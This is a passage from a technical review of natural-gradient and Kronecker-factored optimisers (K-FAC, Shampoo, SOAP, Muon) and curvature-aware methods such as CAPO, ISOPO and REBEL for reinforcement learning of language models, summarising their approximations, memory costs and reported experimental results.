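K-FAC ignores every entry of the Fisher matrix that links weights in different layers. Song and Wu (2018), in *An Empirical Analysis of Proximal Policy Optimization with Kronecker-factored Natural Gradients*, describe this as assuming that the parameters of different layers are independent. The assumption fails when layers change together. In a chain of 32 linear layers with one unit each, raising every weight by 0.1% raises the output by about 3.2%. KL divergence grows with the square of the change in output, so it is $32^2$ times the divergence from changing a single layer. K-FAC adds up the layers' separate divergences and gets only 32 times, which is too low by a factor of 32. The error is probably smaller in transformers, because they have connections that bypass each layer.

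Within a layer, K-FAC treats $zz^\top$ and $uu^\top$ as uncorrelated. A layer with one input and one output shows the error this causes when they are correlated. Suppose that $z^2$ is 9 on half the tokens and 1 on the other half, and that $u^2$ takes the same two values. If large inputs always coincide with large signals, the true curvature is the average of 81 and 1, which is 41. K-FAC multiplies the two averages and gets 25, so a step scaled to reach the KL limit under its estimate would exceed the limit by 64%. If large inputs always coincide with small signals, the true curvature is 9, and a step scaled the same way would use about a third of the limit.

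$U$ is an average over tokens drawn from the model's own distribution, because the Fisher matrix measures how that distribution changes. Supervised training programs often use the observed next token instead, which gives the empirical Fisher matrix. In the earlier example of a policy that writes "yes" with probability 0.99, the true Fisher number is 0.0099. The empirical value is the squared gradient on the training text, which is 0.0001 if the text always has "yes" (99 times too small) and 0.98 if it always has "no" (99 times too large). Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues (2025), in *Purifying Shampoo*, note that the empirical Fisher matrix is generally not a good approximation of the true one.

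Reinforcement learning avoids much of this problem because the policy generates the tokens itself, so at the first update on a batch they are samples from exactly the right distribution. However, to estimate the curvature, the program must use the gradient of the log-probability without multiplying it by the advantage. In the earlier GRPO example, the two right answers out of eight each had an advantage of +1.73, and the six wrong ones each had −0.58. If the program squares the reward-weighted gradients, each right answer counts nine times as much as a wrong one. If all eight answers are right, every advantage is zero and so is the resulting matrix, even though the policy is still sensitive to changes in its parameters.

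### Damping, running averages and stale inverses

Some weight changes hardly affect the model's outputs. In those directions the factors have eigenvalues near zero, so their inverses have very large eigenvalues, and a small sampling error could cause a large step. Damping prevents this by adding a constant to each factor's diagonal before inverting it.

Adding a constant $\lambda$ to the diagonal of $Z \otimes U$ would destroy the structure that makes it easy to invert. Instead, K-FAC programs add about $\sqrt{\lambda}$ to the diagonal of each factor, a method that Wu and colleagues take from Martens and Grosse. With $\lambda = 0.01$, this damping adds 0.1 to each diagonal entry. In a direction where both factors have an eigenvalue of 0.0001, K-FAC multiplies the gradient by 100 million without damping and by about 100 with it. Where both eigenvalues are 10, damping changes the multiplier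 by only 2%. Very strong damping gives the update nearly the same direction as the ordinary gradient, but a different length.

Firouzi (2018) warns in *KF-LAX* that gradients in reinforcement learning are so noisy that a badly chosen damping constant can make training collapse or cancel any gain in sample efficiency. Firouzi tried four constants between 0.0005 and 0.1 on three simple control tasks. The experiments applied K-FAC to an auxiliary network that reduces noise in the policy gradient, while the policy itself followed that gradient directly.

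A single small batch gives a poor estimate of the factors, so the program usually keeps a running average, for example $Z \leftarrow 0.95\, Z + 0.05\, Z_{\text{batch}}$, which draws mainly on the last twenty or so batches. Wu and colleagues say the running average lets their method use small batches. On simulated robots, it learned from 2,500 time steps per update, compared with 25,000 for TRPO. But the average includes the curvature of earlier policies, which may differ from the current policy's. A language-model batch with a million token positions needs less averaging, although positions in the same answer are far from independent.

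Inverting a matrix with $n$ rows takes computation proportional to $n^3$, so programs don't recalculate the inverses at every update. *KFCPO* (Lim and Yoo, 2025) updates the factors at every step but decomposes them only every tenth step. Between decompositions, it applies old inverses to new gradients. If the policy has become more sensitive in some direction since the last inversion, the step in that direction will be too long.

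### One weight matrix at every token position

A transformer uses the same weight matrix at every position in an answer, so the gradient of the answer's log-probability is a sum over positions:

$$\nabla_W \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \sum_t u_t z_t^\top.$$

The outer product of this sum with itself has one term for every pair of positions, so a thousand-token answer gives a million terms. The derivation for a single input covers only the thousand terms that pair a position with itself.

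Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for modern neural network architectures*, distinguish two ways of handling the sum over positions. The "expand" version treats each position as a separate example and drops the terms that link different positions. The "reduce" version averages the inputs over positions and sums the backpropagated gradients, then computes one pair of factors. It suits networks that combine all positions into one prediction, such as the class of an image. The expand version fits language models better because they make a prediction at every position.

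Dropping the terms between positions is exact after a language model's last attention layer, where a layer's output at one position affects only the prediction at that position. Given the preceding text, the log-probability gradient of a sampled token averages to zero, so gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and the dropped terms average to zero. Before the last attention layer, attention carries information to later positions, so the gradient at each position also includes contributions from every later token. Two positions then share many contributions, and the terms between them no longer average to zero.

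Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues cite proofs that the Kronecker approximation of each layer's block is exact for deep linear networks with squared error, including networks that reuse their weights. Language models are not linear and don't use squared error, so the accuracy of the approximation for them has to be tested by experiment.

### The memory needed for a language model

A 4096 by 4096 layer has 16.8 million weights. Its exact Fisher block has $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ entries, which would take more than a thousand terabytes at four bytes each. The two K-FAC factors have 16.8 million entries each and take 134 megabytes together. They have about eight million times fewer entries than the exact block, but still twice as many as the layer has weights.

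The ratio of factor entries to weights is higher for layers that aren't square, because the larger dimension gets squared. A typical feed-forward layer with 4096 inputs and 14,336 outputs has 58.7 million weights, and its factors have 222 million entries, 3.8 times as many. Storing the inverses as well raises this to 7.6 times. Inverting the larger factor takes about 43 times as much computation as inverting the smaller one.

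| Layer | Weights | Entries in the two factors | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4096 × 4096 | 16.8 million | 33.6 million | 2.0 |
| 4096 × 14,336 | 58.7 million | 222 million | 3.8 |
| 4096 × 128,000 (output layer) | 524 million | 16.4 billion | 31 |

With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the factor $U$ for the output layer alone takes about 66 gigabytes. This layer's output is the vector of logits, so $U$ is the average of the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ that appeared in the TRPO calculation. A program could keep only the diagonal of $U$, which has 128,000 entries, or apply K-FAC to the other layers and train this one with an ordinary optimiser.

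Consider a model with 32 blocks, each with four square attention matrices and three feed-forward matrices of the sizes above. It has 7.8 billion weights, excluding the vocabulary layers. The factors take 103 gigabytes, or 205 with their inverses. The four vectors that conjugate gradient stores would take 125 gigabytes, and Adam's two vectors would take 62. These figures support Melo and colleagues' concern about memory, but a large training run could spread the storage over several processors.

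Training only low-rank adapters, which add the product of two thin matrices to each frozen weight matrix, does not reduce this memory much. With a rank of 16, a 4096 by 4096 layer has 128 times fewer trainable weights. But one thin matrix still has 4096 inputs and the other still has 4096 outputs, so the two large factors remain.

Building the factors also takes computation, because for each token the program has to add a 4096 by 4096 outer product to one factor and a 14,336 by 14,336 outer product to the other. Computed directly, these updates take 3.8 times as many multiplications as the token's forward pass through the layer, or about 1.3 times as many as the forward and backward passes combined. The program can reduce this by using only a fraction of the tokens, as TRPO does for its Fisher-vector products.

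*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse et al., 2023) provides earlier evidence that such factors can be calculated for large models. It used a version of K-FAC to compute influence functions for language models with up to 52 billion parameters. Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training example were added, which requires multiplying a gradient by an inverse curvature matrix. The study needed the curvature of a finished model, but in reinforcement learning the policy keeps changing, so the program has to refresh the factors throughout training.

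### Results on games and control tasks

Wu and colleagues combined K-FAC with a KL limit in ACKTR (actor-critic using Kronecker-factored trust region). The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that predicts future reward and so supplies the baseline for the advantages. ACKTR uses K-FAC for both. It multiplies the K-FAC direction $\Delta\theta$ by

$$\eta = \min\left(\eta_{\max},\; \sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{\Delta\theta^\top \hat F\, \Delta\theta}}\right),$$

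where $\hat F$ is the Kronecker approximation. The square root is TRPO's step length with $\hat F$ in place of $F$. On its own, it would stretch even a tiny, noisy gradient until the step used up the KL limit, which the maximum $\eta_{\max}$ prevents. ACKTR has no line search, so it never compares the predicted KL divergence with the true one. Wu and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.001, a tenth of the limit that Schulman and colleagues used for TRPO.

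ACKTR was tested on Atari games against A2C, which uses ordinary gradients, and against TRPO. After 50 million time steps, ACKTR scored 736 to A2C's 582 on Breakout, 21,500 to 15,967 on Q-bert and 13,581 to 8,148 on Beamrider. A2C needed between 2.7 and 5.3 times as many episodes to reach human level on these three games and Pong. On Seaquest, ACKTR and A2C scored about the same and stayed far below human level. These results average only two runs per game. In single runs on a wider set of games, ACKTR scored zero on Enduro and Freeway.

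TRPO learned only two of the six games in 10 million steps, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method, because conjugate gradient took so much computation that TRPO had to use a smaller network. Even with the smaller network, TRPO processed fewer than 180 time steps per second, compared with more than 700 for ACKTR.

After a million steps, ACKTR clearly beat both baselines on six of eight simulated robot tasks. In longer runs, the final scores were similar, and ACKTR's main advantage was speed. It reached the target on Ant in 3,660 episodes, compared with 60,156 for TRPO. But on Swimmer, TRPO needed only about a quarter as many episodes as ACKTR. The figures for the longer runs average the best three of eight random seeds, so they are weak evidence of how often each method fails.

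Wu and colleagues report that ACKTR adds at most 25% to computing time. By their measured speeds, it took 18% to 19% more time per step than A2C at the batch sizes in the main experiments, and 36% to 42% more on Atari at equal batch sizes. However, ACKTR learned equally well from batches of 160 and 640 steps, whereas A2C needed noticeably more data with the larger batch.

Song and Wu then combined K-FAC with PPO's clipping. They measured the true KL divergence after each update and adjusted the learning rate for the next one. They divided the rate by 1.5 if the divergence was at least twice the target of 0.002, and multiplied it by 1.5 if the divergence was at most half the target. This rule corrects for errors in the K-FAC estimate, but only after a bad step has changed the policy. Their method made two updates per batch, compared with 320 for ordinary PPO.

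The combination learned faster than PPO on three simulated robot tasks (HalfCheetah, Reacher and Hopper) and about equally fast on a fourth. On Humanoid, the hardest task, it overtook PPO only after about four million steps. PPO did far better on Swimmer. A single update per batch generally worked best, but then clipping has no effect and the method is essentially ACKTR. Song and Wu suggest that clipping and the KL rule serve the same purpose, and that K-FAC's long update steps may do harm when repeated on the same data.

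Lim and Yoo applied K-FAC to tasks with a safety constraint, in which a simulated robot must reach a goal or press a button while keeping its contact with hazards below a limit. Their method, KFCPO, scales each step by a rule like ACKTR's, then measures the true KL divergence and undoes the update if the divergence exceeds the threshold. This is stricter than Song and Wu's rule because a step that is too large never takes effect, but unlike TRPO's line search, KFCPO doesn't try a shorter step.

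On one goal task, KFCPO's average return was 50.2% higher than that of the best baseline that stayed within the cost limit, and on another it was 10.3% higher. On the first task, constrained policy optimisation, a TRPO-like method, had a higher return but exceeded the limit. On the two button tasks, only KFCPO stayed within the limit, and every method had a low return. Lim and Yoo attribute the baselines' violations partly to errors in the conjugate gradient method. Their experiments can't confirm this, because KFCPO also introduced the rollback and a new way of balancing reward against cost, and no test changed K-FAC alone. Each result comes from three runs.

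In *Stable Gradients for Stable Learning at Scale in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Castanyer and colleagues (2025) trained larger networks using a related Kronecker-factored optimiser and extra connections between layers. They too tested it on games and control tasks, so none of this evidence comes from language models. The policies in the experiments by Wu, Song, Lim and their co-authors had at most 512 units in a fully connected layer, and the simulator calculated the reward, so there was no reward model to exploit. The results do show that K-FAC can save samples in reinforcement learning, which would be valuable for language models because generating answers is so slow.

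### Shampoo, SOAP and Muon

Recent optimisers use similar matrix structure without estimating the Fisher matrix. Gupta and colleagues introduced Shampoo in 2018. For each layer, it keeps running averages of two products of the training gradient $G$ and uses their inverse fourth roots:

$$L = \mathbb{E}[G G^\top], \qquad R = \mathbb{E}[G^\top G], \qquad \Delta W = L^{-1/4}\, G\, R^{-1/4}.$$

If $G$ is the log-probability gradient from a single token, $uz^\top$, then $GG^\top = \|z\|^2\, uu^\top$ and $G^\top G = \|u\|^2\, zz^\top$. So $L$ is a weighted version of K-FAC's $U$, and $R$ is a weighted version of its $Z$.

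In practice, $G$ is the reward-weighted gradient averaged over a whole batch. Gradients from good and bad answers partly cancel before Shampoo squares the average to form $L$ and $R$, so these matrices no longer measure how sensitive the policy is to its parameters. The fourth roots also change how the step scales with the reward. If every reward doubles, Shampoo's update stays the same once the averages in $L$ and $R$ have adjusted, whereas the natural gradient doubles unless a KL limit rescales it.

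*DyKAF* (Yudin, Grishina et al., 2025) interprets Shampoo as an approximation of the empirical Fisher matrix and shows that it becomes less accurate when successive gradients point in different directions. In a test with random 32 by 32 gradients, Shampoo's error was well above that of the best possible Kronecker product, while the paper's own method of updating the factors came close to the best.

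A distributed version of Shampoo won a track of AlgoPerf, a competition for neural-network training algorithms, while recalculating its inverse roots only every 100 steps. It also used grafting, which keeps the direction of Shampoo's update for each layer but takes the length from Adam's update. Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues found that without grafting, Shampoo on this schedule did worse than a standard version of Adam on an image classification task at every setting they tried, and many runs diverged. They traced this to outdated and wrongly scaled eigenvalues, and argue that outdated eigenvalues are a problem for K-FAC too.

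SOAP (Vyas and colleagues, 2025) corrects the eigenvalues at every step. It rotates the gradient into the eigenvectors of $L$ and $R$, applies Adam there and rotates the result back. The eigenvectors can go longer without an update than the eigenvalues. In image experiments by Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues, computing the eigenvectors once at the start and almost never again gave a final training loss of about 0.12, compared with 0.3 for Adam. Keeping them accurate during the first tenth of training reduced the loss to 0.04, while doing so only during the last tenth left it near 0.1. Early accuracy may matter less in fine-tuning, which starts from a trained network, but the paper leaves large language models to future work.

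Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, stores neither $L$ nor $R$. It takes a running average of the gradient, writes it as $P D Q^\top$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of singular values, and replaces it with $PQ^\top$. The update then has the same strength in every direction that appears in the gradient. Yudin and colleagues state that Muon doesn't approximate curvature, but Zhang, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Double Preconditioning (DoPr)*, class it with Adam and Shampoo as an approximation of the covariance of past gradients. The disagreement arises because Shampoo's formula also gives exactly $PQ^\top$ if $L$ and $R$ are calculated from the current gradient alone. Either way, Muon uses no information about how a weight change affects the policy's output probabilities.

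| Method | Source of its matrices | Update for one layer | Approximates a KL metric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-FAC | Layer inputs, and signals for tokens sampled from the model | $U^{-1} G Z^{-1}$ | Yes |
| Shampoo | Averages of past training gradients | $L^{-1/4} G R^{-1/4}$ | No |
| SOAP | Averages of past training gradients | Adam in the principal directions of $L$ and $R$ | No |
| Muon | Running average of the gradient | $PQ^\top$ | No |

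Shampoo can approximate a KL metric if it uses different gradients. Eschenhagen, Defazio and colleagues describe a variant called Tensor Normal Training, which estimates the true Fisher matrix by calculating Shampoo's matrices from outputs sampled from the model.

Zhang, Shah and colleagues use only part of K-FAC. They multiply the gradient by $Z^{-1}$, leave out $U$ and pass the result to Adam or Muon. This avoids the 66-gigabyte output factor, and $Z$ for that layer has only 4096 rows. They used low-rank adapters to fine-tune a three-billion-parameter Llama model on worked mathematics solutions. At most learning rates, multiplying by $Z^{-1}$ raised the best accuracy on grade-school problems but did not lower the training loss. The training was supervised, and the update no longer follows the natural gradient, but the experiment shows that using one of the two factors is practical on a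 model of that size.

A developer can keep any of these optimisers within a KL limit by measuring the divergence after each step, as Song and Wu, and Lim and Yoo, do. With Shampoo, SOAP or Muon, however, the limit controls only how far the policy moves, and the direction of the step is not an estimate of the natural gradient.

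## Curvature-aware updates tried on language models

K-FAC uses curvature to change the direction of every update. Most recent work on language models uses curvature in a way that takes less compute. These methods predict how far an update will move the policy, then drop or shrink the parts that would move it too far. The best evidence that this stabilises training comes from a single method, CAPO, tested on one seven-billion-parameter model with a verifiable reward. The closest experiment with a learned reward is REBEL, which uses a natural gradient in its theory but trains with an ordinary optimiser.

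### Measuring curvature along a single step

Predicting the effect of one step takes far less memory than inverting the Fisher matrix. In a linear layer with input $z$ and backpropagated signal $u$, a small weight change $V$ alters the sampled token's log-probability by about $u^\top V z$. If links between token positions are ignored, the predicted KL divergence is half the average square of these changes:

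$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}\big[(u^\top V z)^2\big].$$

The program needs only one number per token and never builds the Fisher matrix.

The quadratic approximation behind this formula seems to hold well in language models. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, made small changes to the internal activations of 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and compared the predicted KL divergence with the measured one. Across 99 measurements, the ratio of measured to predicted divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224. The tests involved no reinforcement learning or weight updates, so they don't show how large a training step can be before the prediction fails.

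### CAPO: masking the tokens that move the policy most

Melo and colleagues built curvature-aware policy optimisation (CAPO) on predictions of this kind. They ruled out K-FAC because it needs too much memory, though they give no figures. CAPO instead models only the last layer, whose outputs are the logits. There the signal is $u = e_a - p$, where $p$ is the next-token distribution and $e_a$ has a 1 for the sampled token and 0 everywhere else.

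For each token in the batch, the program works out the change $\Delta W$ that Adam would make to the last layer if it trained on that token alone. It then predicts two effects of this change:

$$m_F = \tfrac12 (u^\top \delta)^2, \qquad m_H = A\Big[u^\top \delta + \tfrac12 (u^\top \delta)^2 - \tfrac12\, \delta^\top M \delta\Big], \qquad \delta = \Delta W z.$$

Here $A$ is the token's advantage, $\delta$ is the change in the logits and $M$ is the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$ from the TRPO calculation. The first quantity estimates the KL divergence. The second estimates the change in expected reward, using the gradient and Hessian (matrix of second derivatives) of that reward. If either quantity falls outside its limits, CAPO masks the token. It then updates all the layers with ordinary GRPO on the remaining tokens, so it never calculates a natural gradient.

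The bracket in $m_H$ is, to second order, the relative change in the sampled token's probability. The main experiment set the limits at 0.0001 for $m_F$ and 0.01 for $m_H$. Ignoring how the loss averages over tokens, the program therefore masks a token with an advantage of 1 if the step from that token alone would change its probability by more than about 1%. This is closer to a clipping rule applied before the update than to a KL limit on the whole policy.

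The limit on $m_F$ is also stricter than a KL limit for unlikely tokens. Suppose "no" has a probability of 0.01 and a step changes that probability by 1.4%. The formula for $m_F$ gives 0.0001 nats, which is the limit, but the true KL divergence at that position is about a hundredth of that, because the formula uses a single sampled token instead of averaging over the vocabulary.

Melo and colleagues prove that CAPO's updates never lower the expected reward, but the theorem's conditions differ from those of the experiments, so the case for CAPO depends on its experimental results. The theorem assumes that CAPO accepts a step only if its predicted gain exceeds a positive threshold. In the experiments, CAPO accepts any predicted change between −0.01 and 0.01, so it can keep a slightly harmful token and drop a very helpful one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the theorem would require a predicted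 gain of about 280 times the largest advantage.

### Results under ordinary and aggressive settings

The experiments trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset of competition problems, with a verifiable reward for correct answers. Each method ran with five random seeds, one update per batch and no reference penalty. The aggressive settings multiplied the learning rate by five and cut the batch size to one twelfth.

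| | Standard settings | Aggressive settings |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | $3 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Answers per update | 1,152 | 96 |
| Answers in 100 updates | 115,200 | 9,600 |
| Time per run on four H100 processors | about a day | about 4 hours |
| Result | GRPO stable | GRPO, Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE collapsed; CAPO stable |

REINFORCE is the plain policy gradient, and Dr. GRPO is a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation. Under the aggressive settings, all three baselines learned quickly at first and then fell well below the accuracy of the untrained model. Adding CAPO's mask to each baseline prevented the collapse. The mask removed about 8% of tokens at its peak, early in training, and less than 2% for most of the run. It took about 3% of each update's time and used 2 gigabytes of temporary memory.

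CAPO matched standard GRPO on MATH with one-thirtieth as many generated answers, and on the average of eight other test sets with one-ninth as many. If the comparison covers GRPO's whole run, CAPO needed about 3,840 answers, or 40 updates. But the runs behind the thirtyfold figure differ in learning rate and batch size as well as in the mask. The aggressive settings made every method faster, and the mask kept the run with those settings from collapsing. GRPO with intermediate settings might achieve part of the saving without the mask.

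Simpler safeguards did worse in the same set-up. Melo and colleagues made two or five updates per batch so that clipping could take effect, but the usual clipping band of 0.8 to 1.2 did not prevent collapse. Narrower bands helped but lowered accuracy. They also tried reference penalties much stronger than the coefficient of 0.001 used in the earlier experiments. A coefficient of 1.0 reduced the instability but also lowered accuracy.

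It is less clear how much the curvature estimate contributes, because the ablations do not include masking the same share of tokens at random. One result suggests that the quality of the prediction matters. When the program predicted each step as a plain gradient step instead of an Adam step, GRPO with the mask stayed stable, but Dr. GRPO and REINFORCE with the mask collapsed. The predicted KL divergence for whole batches was also much higher in the runs that collapsed.

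The thresholds are a practical weakness because they depend on the algorithm. The best threshold for $m_H$ was 200 times as high for REINFORCE as for Dr. GRPO, while the best threshold for $m_F$ was one-hundredth as high. A developer who changes the algorithm would have to search for new thresholds, although Melo and colleagues note that the search requires only the training problems.

### ISOPO: scaling whole answers

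CAPO either keeps a token or drops it. Abrahamsen (2025), in *ISOPO*, proposes keeping every answer but shrinking those that would move the policy most. For each layer, the program calculates the gradient $V_i$ of answer $i$'s log-probability, before multiplying by the advantage. It divides this gradient by its Fisher norm, the square root of the average squared change that a step along $V_i$ would cause in log-probabilities. Only then does it multiply by the advantage $A_i$ and add up the answers:

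$$G = \sum_i \frac{A_i}{\sqrt{\|V_i\|_{\mathrm{Fisher}}^2 + \rho}}\; V_i, \qquad \|V_i\|_{\mathrm{Fisher}}^2 \approx \frac{\sum_j (u_j^\top V_i z_j)^2}{\sum_j \|u_j\|^2 \|z_j\|^2}.$$

The constant $\rho$ prevents division by a number close to zero. The sums run over token positions from a sample of the batch, and the denominator removes the overall scale of their gradients. As in the "expand" version of K-FAC, the estimate treats gradients at different positions as uncorrelated.

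Suppose two answers have the same advantage, but the second has ten times the Fisher norm of the first. In an ordinary policy gradient, the second answer's contribution alone would cause a hundred times as much KL divergence as the first's alone. Dividing each contribution by its Fisher norm makes the two amounts equal. This scaling changes how much each answer counts but not the direction of its gradient, so it corrects less than the natural gradient does.

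The second variant of ISOPO also takes account of how the answers' gradients overlap. It stacks the gradients of $m$ answers as the rows of a matrix $J$ and calculates

$$G = J^\top (J J^\top + cI)^{-1} A,$$

where $A$ is now the list of advantages and $c$ is a damping constant. The matrix $JJ^\top$ holds the inner products between the answers' gradients, so for eight answers it has 64 entries, however large the layer is.

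For example, suppose three answers each have a gradient of length 1 and an advantage of +1. Two are near copies with the same gradient, and the third has a gradient at right angles to theirs. An ordinary gradient step moves twice as far in the copies' direction as in the third answer's. With very little damping, ISOPO moves equally far in both directions.

The same formula can be written as $(J^\top J + cI)^{-1} J^\top A$, which is a damped natural gradient for the layer, with the Fisher matrix estimated from the same $m$ answers. It avoids K-FAC's large factors without assuming that inputs and signals are uncorrelated. However, a Fisher matrix estimated from eight answers will be noisy and have curvature in at most eight directions.

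Abrahamsen tested both variants on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, using a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, a verifiable reward and no reference penalty. After 50 steps, dividing by the Fisher norm had raised the validation score and reduced the KL divergence from the initial policy. Dividing by the gradient's ordinary length also raised the score but did not reduce the divergence. This is the note's most useful result because it suggests that the Fisher estimate has a benefit beyond simple normalisation.

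The validation curves are weaker evidence. For the scaling variant, the plot shows the best of two ISOPO runs at each point, compared with the best of three for GRPO and REINFORCE. A best-of-three curve can hide a run that collapsed. The ISOPO runs in this plot also used a different scaling formula from the runs that reduced the drift, so the two results are for different methods. For the variant with inner products, the plot shows the median and range of three runs. All the runs passed the scaled gradient to AdamW, which rescales it again for each parameter, so the bound on each answer's KL divergence doesn't apply to the actual update.

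### REBEL: regressing differences in reward

With little damping, the second ISOPO variant changes each answer's log-probability in proportion to its advantage, at least to first order. Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, turn a similar target into a training loss. They start from the problem of maximising the reward minus $1/\eta$ times the KL divergence from the old policy $\pi_t$, not from a fixed reference. Its exact solution is

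$$\pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_t(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta\, r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

The program can't calculate $Z(x)$, which is a sum over all possible answers. But $Z(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the program compares two answers $y$ and $y'$. REBEL therefore samples pairs of answers and minimises the squared error

$$\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_t(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y' \mid x)}{\pi_t(y' \mid x)}\right) - \big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)\right]^2.$$

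Suppose the reward model scores two answers 2.0 and 1.0, and $\eta = 0.5$. The loss is zero when the ratio of the first answer's probability to the second's is $e^{0.5} \approx 1.65$ times what it was under the old policy. If an update raises the ratio further, the loss pushes it back down. An ordinary policy gradient would keep raising the probability of the better answer.

Gao and colleagues prove that one Gauss-Newton step on the regression gives the natural policy gradient. The step treats the log-probabilities as linear in the parameters and solves the resulting least-squares problem exactly. This would again require the inverse Fisher matrix, so their experiments minimise the loss with AdamW instead. How closely the result approaches the KL-limited solution therefore depends on how well AdamW fits the reward differences. They also prove that, given enough rounds and a small regression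 error, at least one policy produced during training comes close in reward-model score to any policy that the training data covers.

These experiments used learned rewards, unlike those with CAPO and ISOPO. In the main test, Pythia models learned to summarise forum posts, each with a reward model of the same size. GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. The table gives averages over three seeds.

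| Policy | Method | Win rate | Reward-model score | KL from the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 |
| 1.4 billion | REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 |
| 2.8 billion | PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 |
| 2.8 billion | REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 |

REBEL won more comparisons at both sizes, and it needed less time and memory than PPO because it has no value network. It also moved further from the starting model, so its higher score doesn't prove that it gained more per unit of KL divergence. With 6.9 billion parameters, its lead over PPO shrank to 0.5 percentage points (78.1% against 77.6%), and the PPO figure came from another paper.

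In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues ran REBEL for three rounds on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a different reward model, generating new answers for the whole dataset in each round. On Arena Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the score rose from 22.3 to 34.5 after the first round, then fell to 30.4 and 30.0. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, the length-adjusted win rate rose from 22.9% to 48.3% and then stayed near 50%. Gao and colleagues suspect overfitting to the training prompts. Over-optimisation of the reward model could produce the same pattern, and staying close to the old policy in each round would not prevent it.

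*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) later adapted the same regression to distributionally robust training, which prepares the policy for data that differs somewhat from the training data. The method treats the reward function as a noisy approximation of the one annotators actually use. This addresses possible errors in the reward, which curvature can't correct because the Fisher matrix contains no information about whether the reward is right.

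### Muon and low-rank updates

Researchers have tested Muon more often than any method that estimates curvature, although it uses no KL metric. The main experiments all used verifiable or rule-based rewards, and their results seem at first to conflict.

*Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) reports that Muon failed in all eight combinations of two algorithms, two datasets of mathematics problems and two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Accuracy stayed near zero and often fell below that of the initial model. The paper attributes the failure to Muon giving every direction in the gradient equal strength. Policy gradients from sampled answers are noisy, and Muon amplifies the noisy directions until they are as strong as the informative ones. A modified version called Pion, which suppresses the weak directions, trained faster than AdamW. The opposite modification, which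 suppresses the strong directions, made training collapse, as unmodified Muon did.

But Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, trained Qwen3 models of the same two sizes with GRPO on mathematics and found no such collapse. They tuned the learning rate separately for each optimiser and used three seeds. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 77.8% on MATH-500 with AdamW and 78.2% with Muon, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Muon therefore doesn't inevitably cause the collapse in these models. The most likely explanations are the learning rate and the way each implementation scales the update.

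Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, show how much the size of the weight updates matters. They trained Qwen2.5 models on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks that rewards completion. In one comparison, a half-billion-parameter model succeeded in 38.4% of tasks late in training with AdamW and 65.6% with Muon. But Muon's typical weight change was 3.5 times as large. When a different scaling rule made Muon's changes slightly smaller than AdamW's, the model trained with Muon succeeded in only 25.5% of tasks.

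AdamW could not catch up by taking larger steps, because higher learning rates eliminated nearly all its success on this task. Under the same clipping and reference penalty, Muon remained stable with larger updates than AdamW could tolerate. The reason is uncertain because the new scaling rule also changed how the update was divided between layers. The advantage was smaller in larger models. With three billion parameters and another GRPO variant, tuned AdamW and Muon succeeded in 94.0% and 93.6% of tasks, respectively.

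Zhao and colleagues found that Muon worked best with learning rates two to four times as high as AdamW's. At equal rates, AdamW usually moved the policy further from the initial one in KL divergence, so a developer who compares optimisers at equal learning rates is usually comparing policies that have moved different distances. KL divergence was also a better guide to how much the model forgot than either the learning rate or the accumulated size of the weight changes, which bears on whether to measure steps in parameters or in outputs.

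Another approach restricts the update to a few directions. Chen, Zhao and Wen (2026), in *Spectral-Driven Adaptive-Rank Optimizer for Large Language Model Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that as reinforcement learning proceeds, an increasing share of each gradient's squared length falls in its strongest directions. This concentration did not occur in supervised fine-tuning and mostly disappeared with a random reward. Their optimiser, Ares, estimates how many directions matter from the entropy of these shares. Four directions with equal shares count as 4, while four with shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% count as about 1.2. Ares drops the weaker directions and passes the rest to an AdamW-style update. Chen and colleagues report that, with verifiable rewards, Ares achieves higher average accuracy than widely used optimisers.

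Pion and Ares both rely on the assumption that a gradient's weak directions are mostly noise. This assumption concerns the reward signal, not how much the policy's outputs change when its parameters move. A natural gradient can instead lengthen the step along a weak direction if moving that way hardly changes the outputs. Ares uses low-rank structure in the gradient and does not estimate a low-rank Fisher matrix, so its success is not evidence for or against natural gradients.

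### The missing test of K-FAC

A search of preprints in October 2026 found no experiment that used K-FAC to train a language-model policy on a learned reward, and none that tested SOAP or Shampoo in reinforcement learning of language models. The search could have missed a comparison in an appendix. The remaining evidence comes from games and simulated robots, including results by Wu and colleagues and by Lim and Yoo.

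The objection to K-FAC on language models therefore rests on an estimate of how much memory it would need, not on failed runs. A fair test would compare K-FAC and AdamW at the same KL divergence per update, because an optimiser can look better just by taking larger steps, as Muon did on ALFWorld. With a learned reward, the test would also have to score the answers by something other than the reward model, since a more efficient optimiser might just over-optimise the reward sooner.

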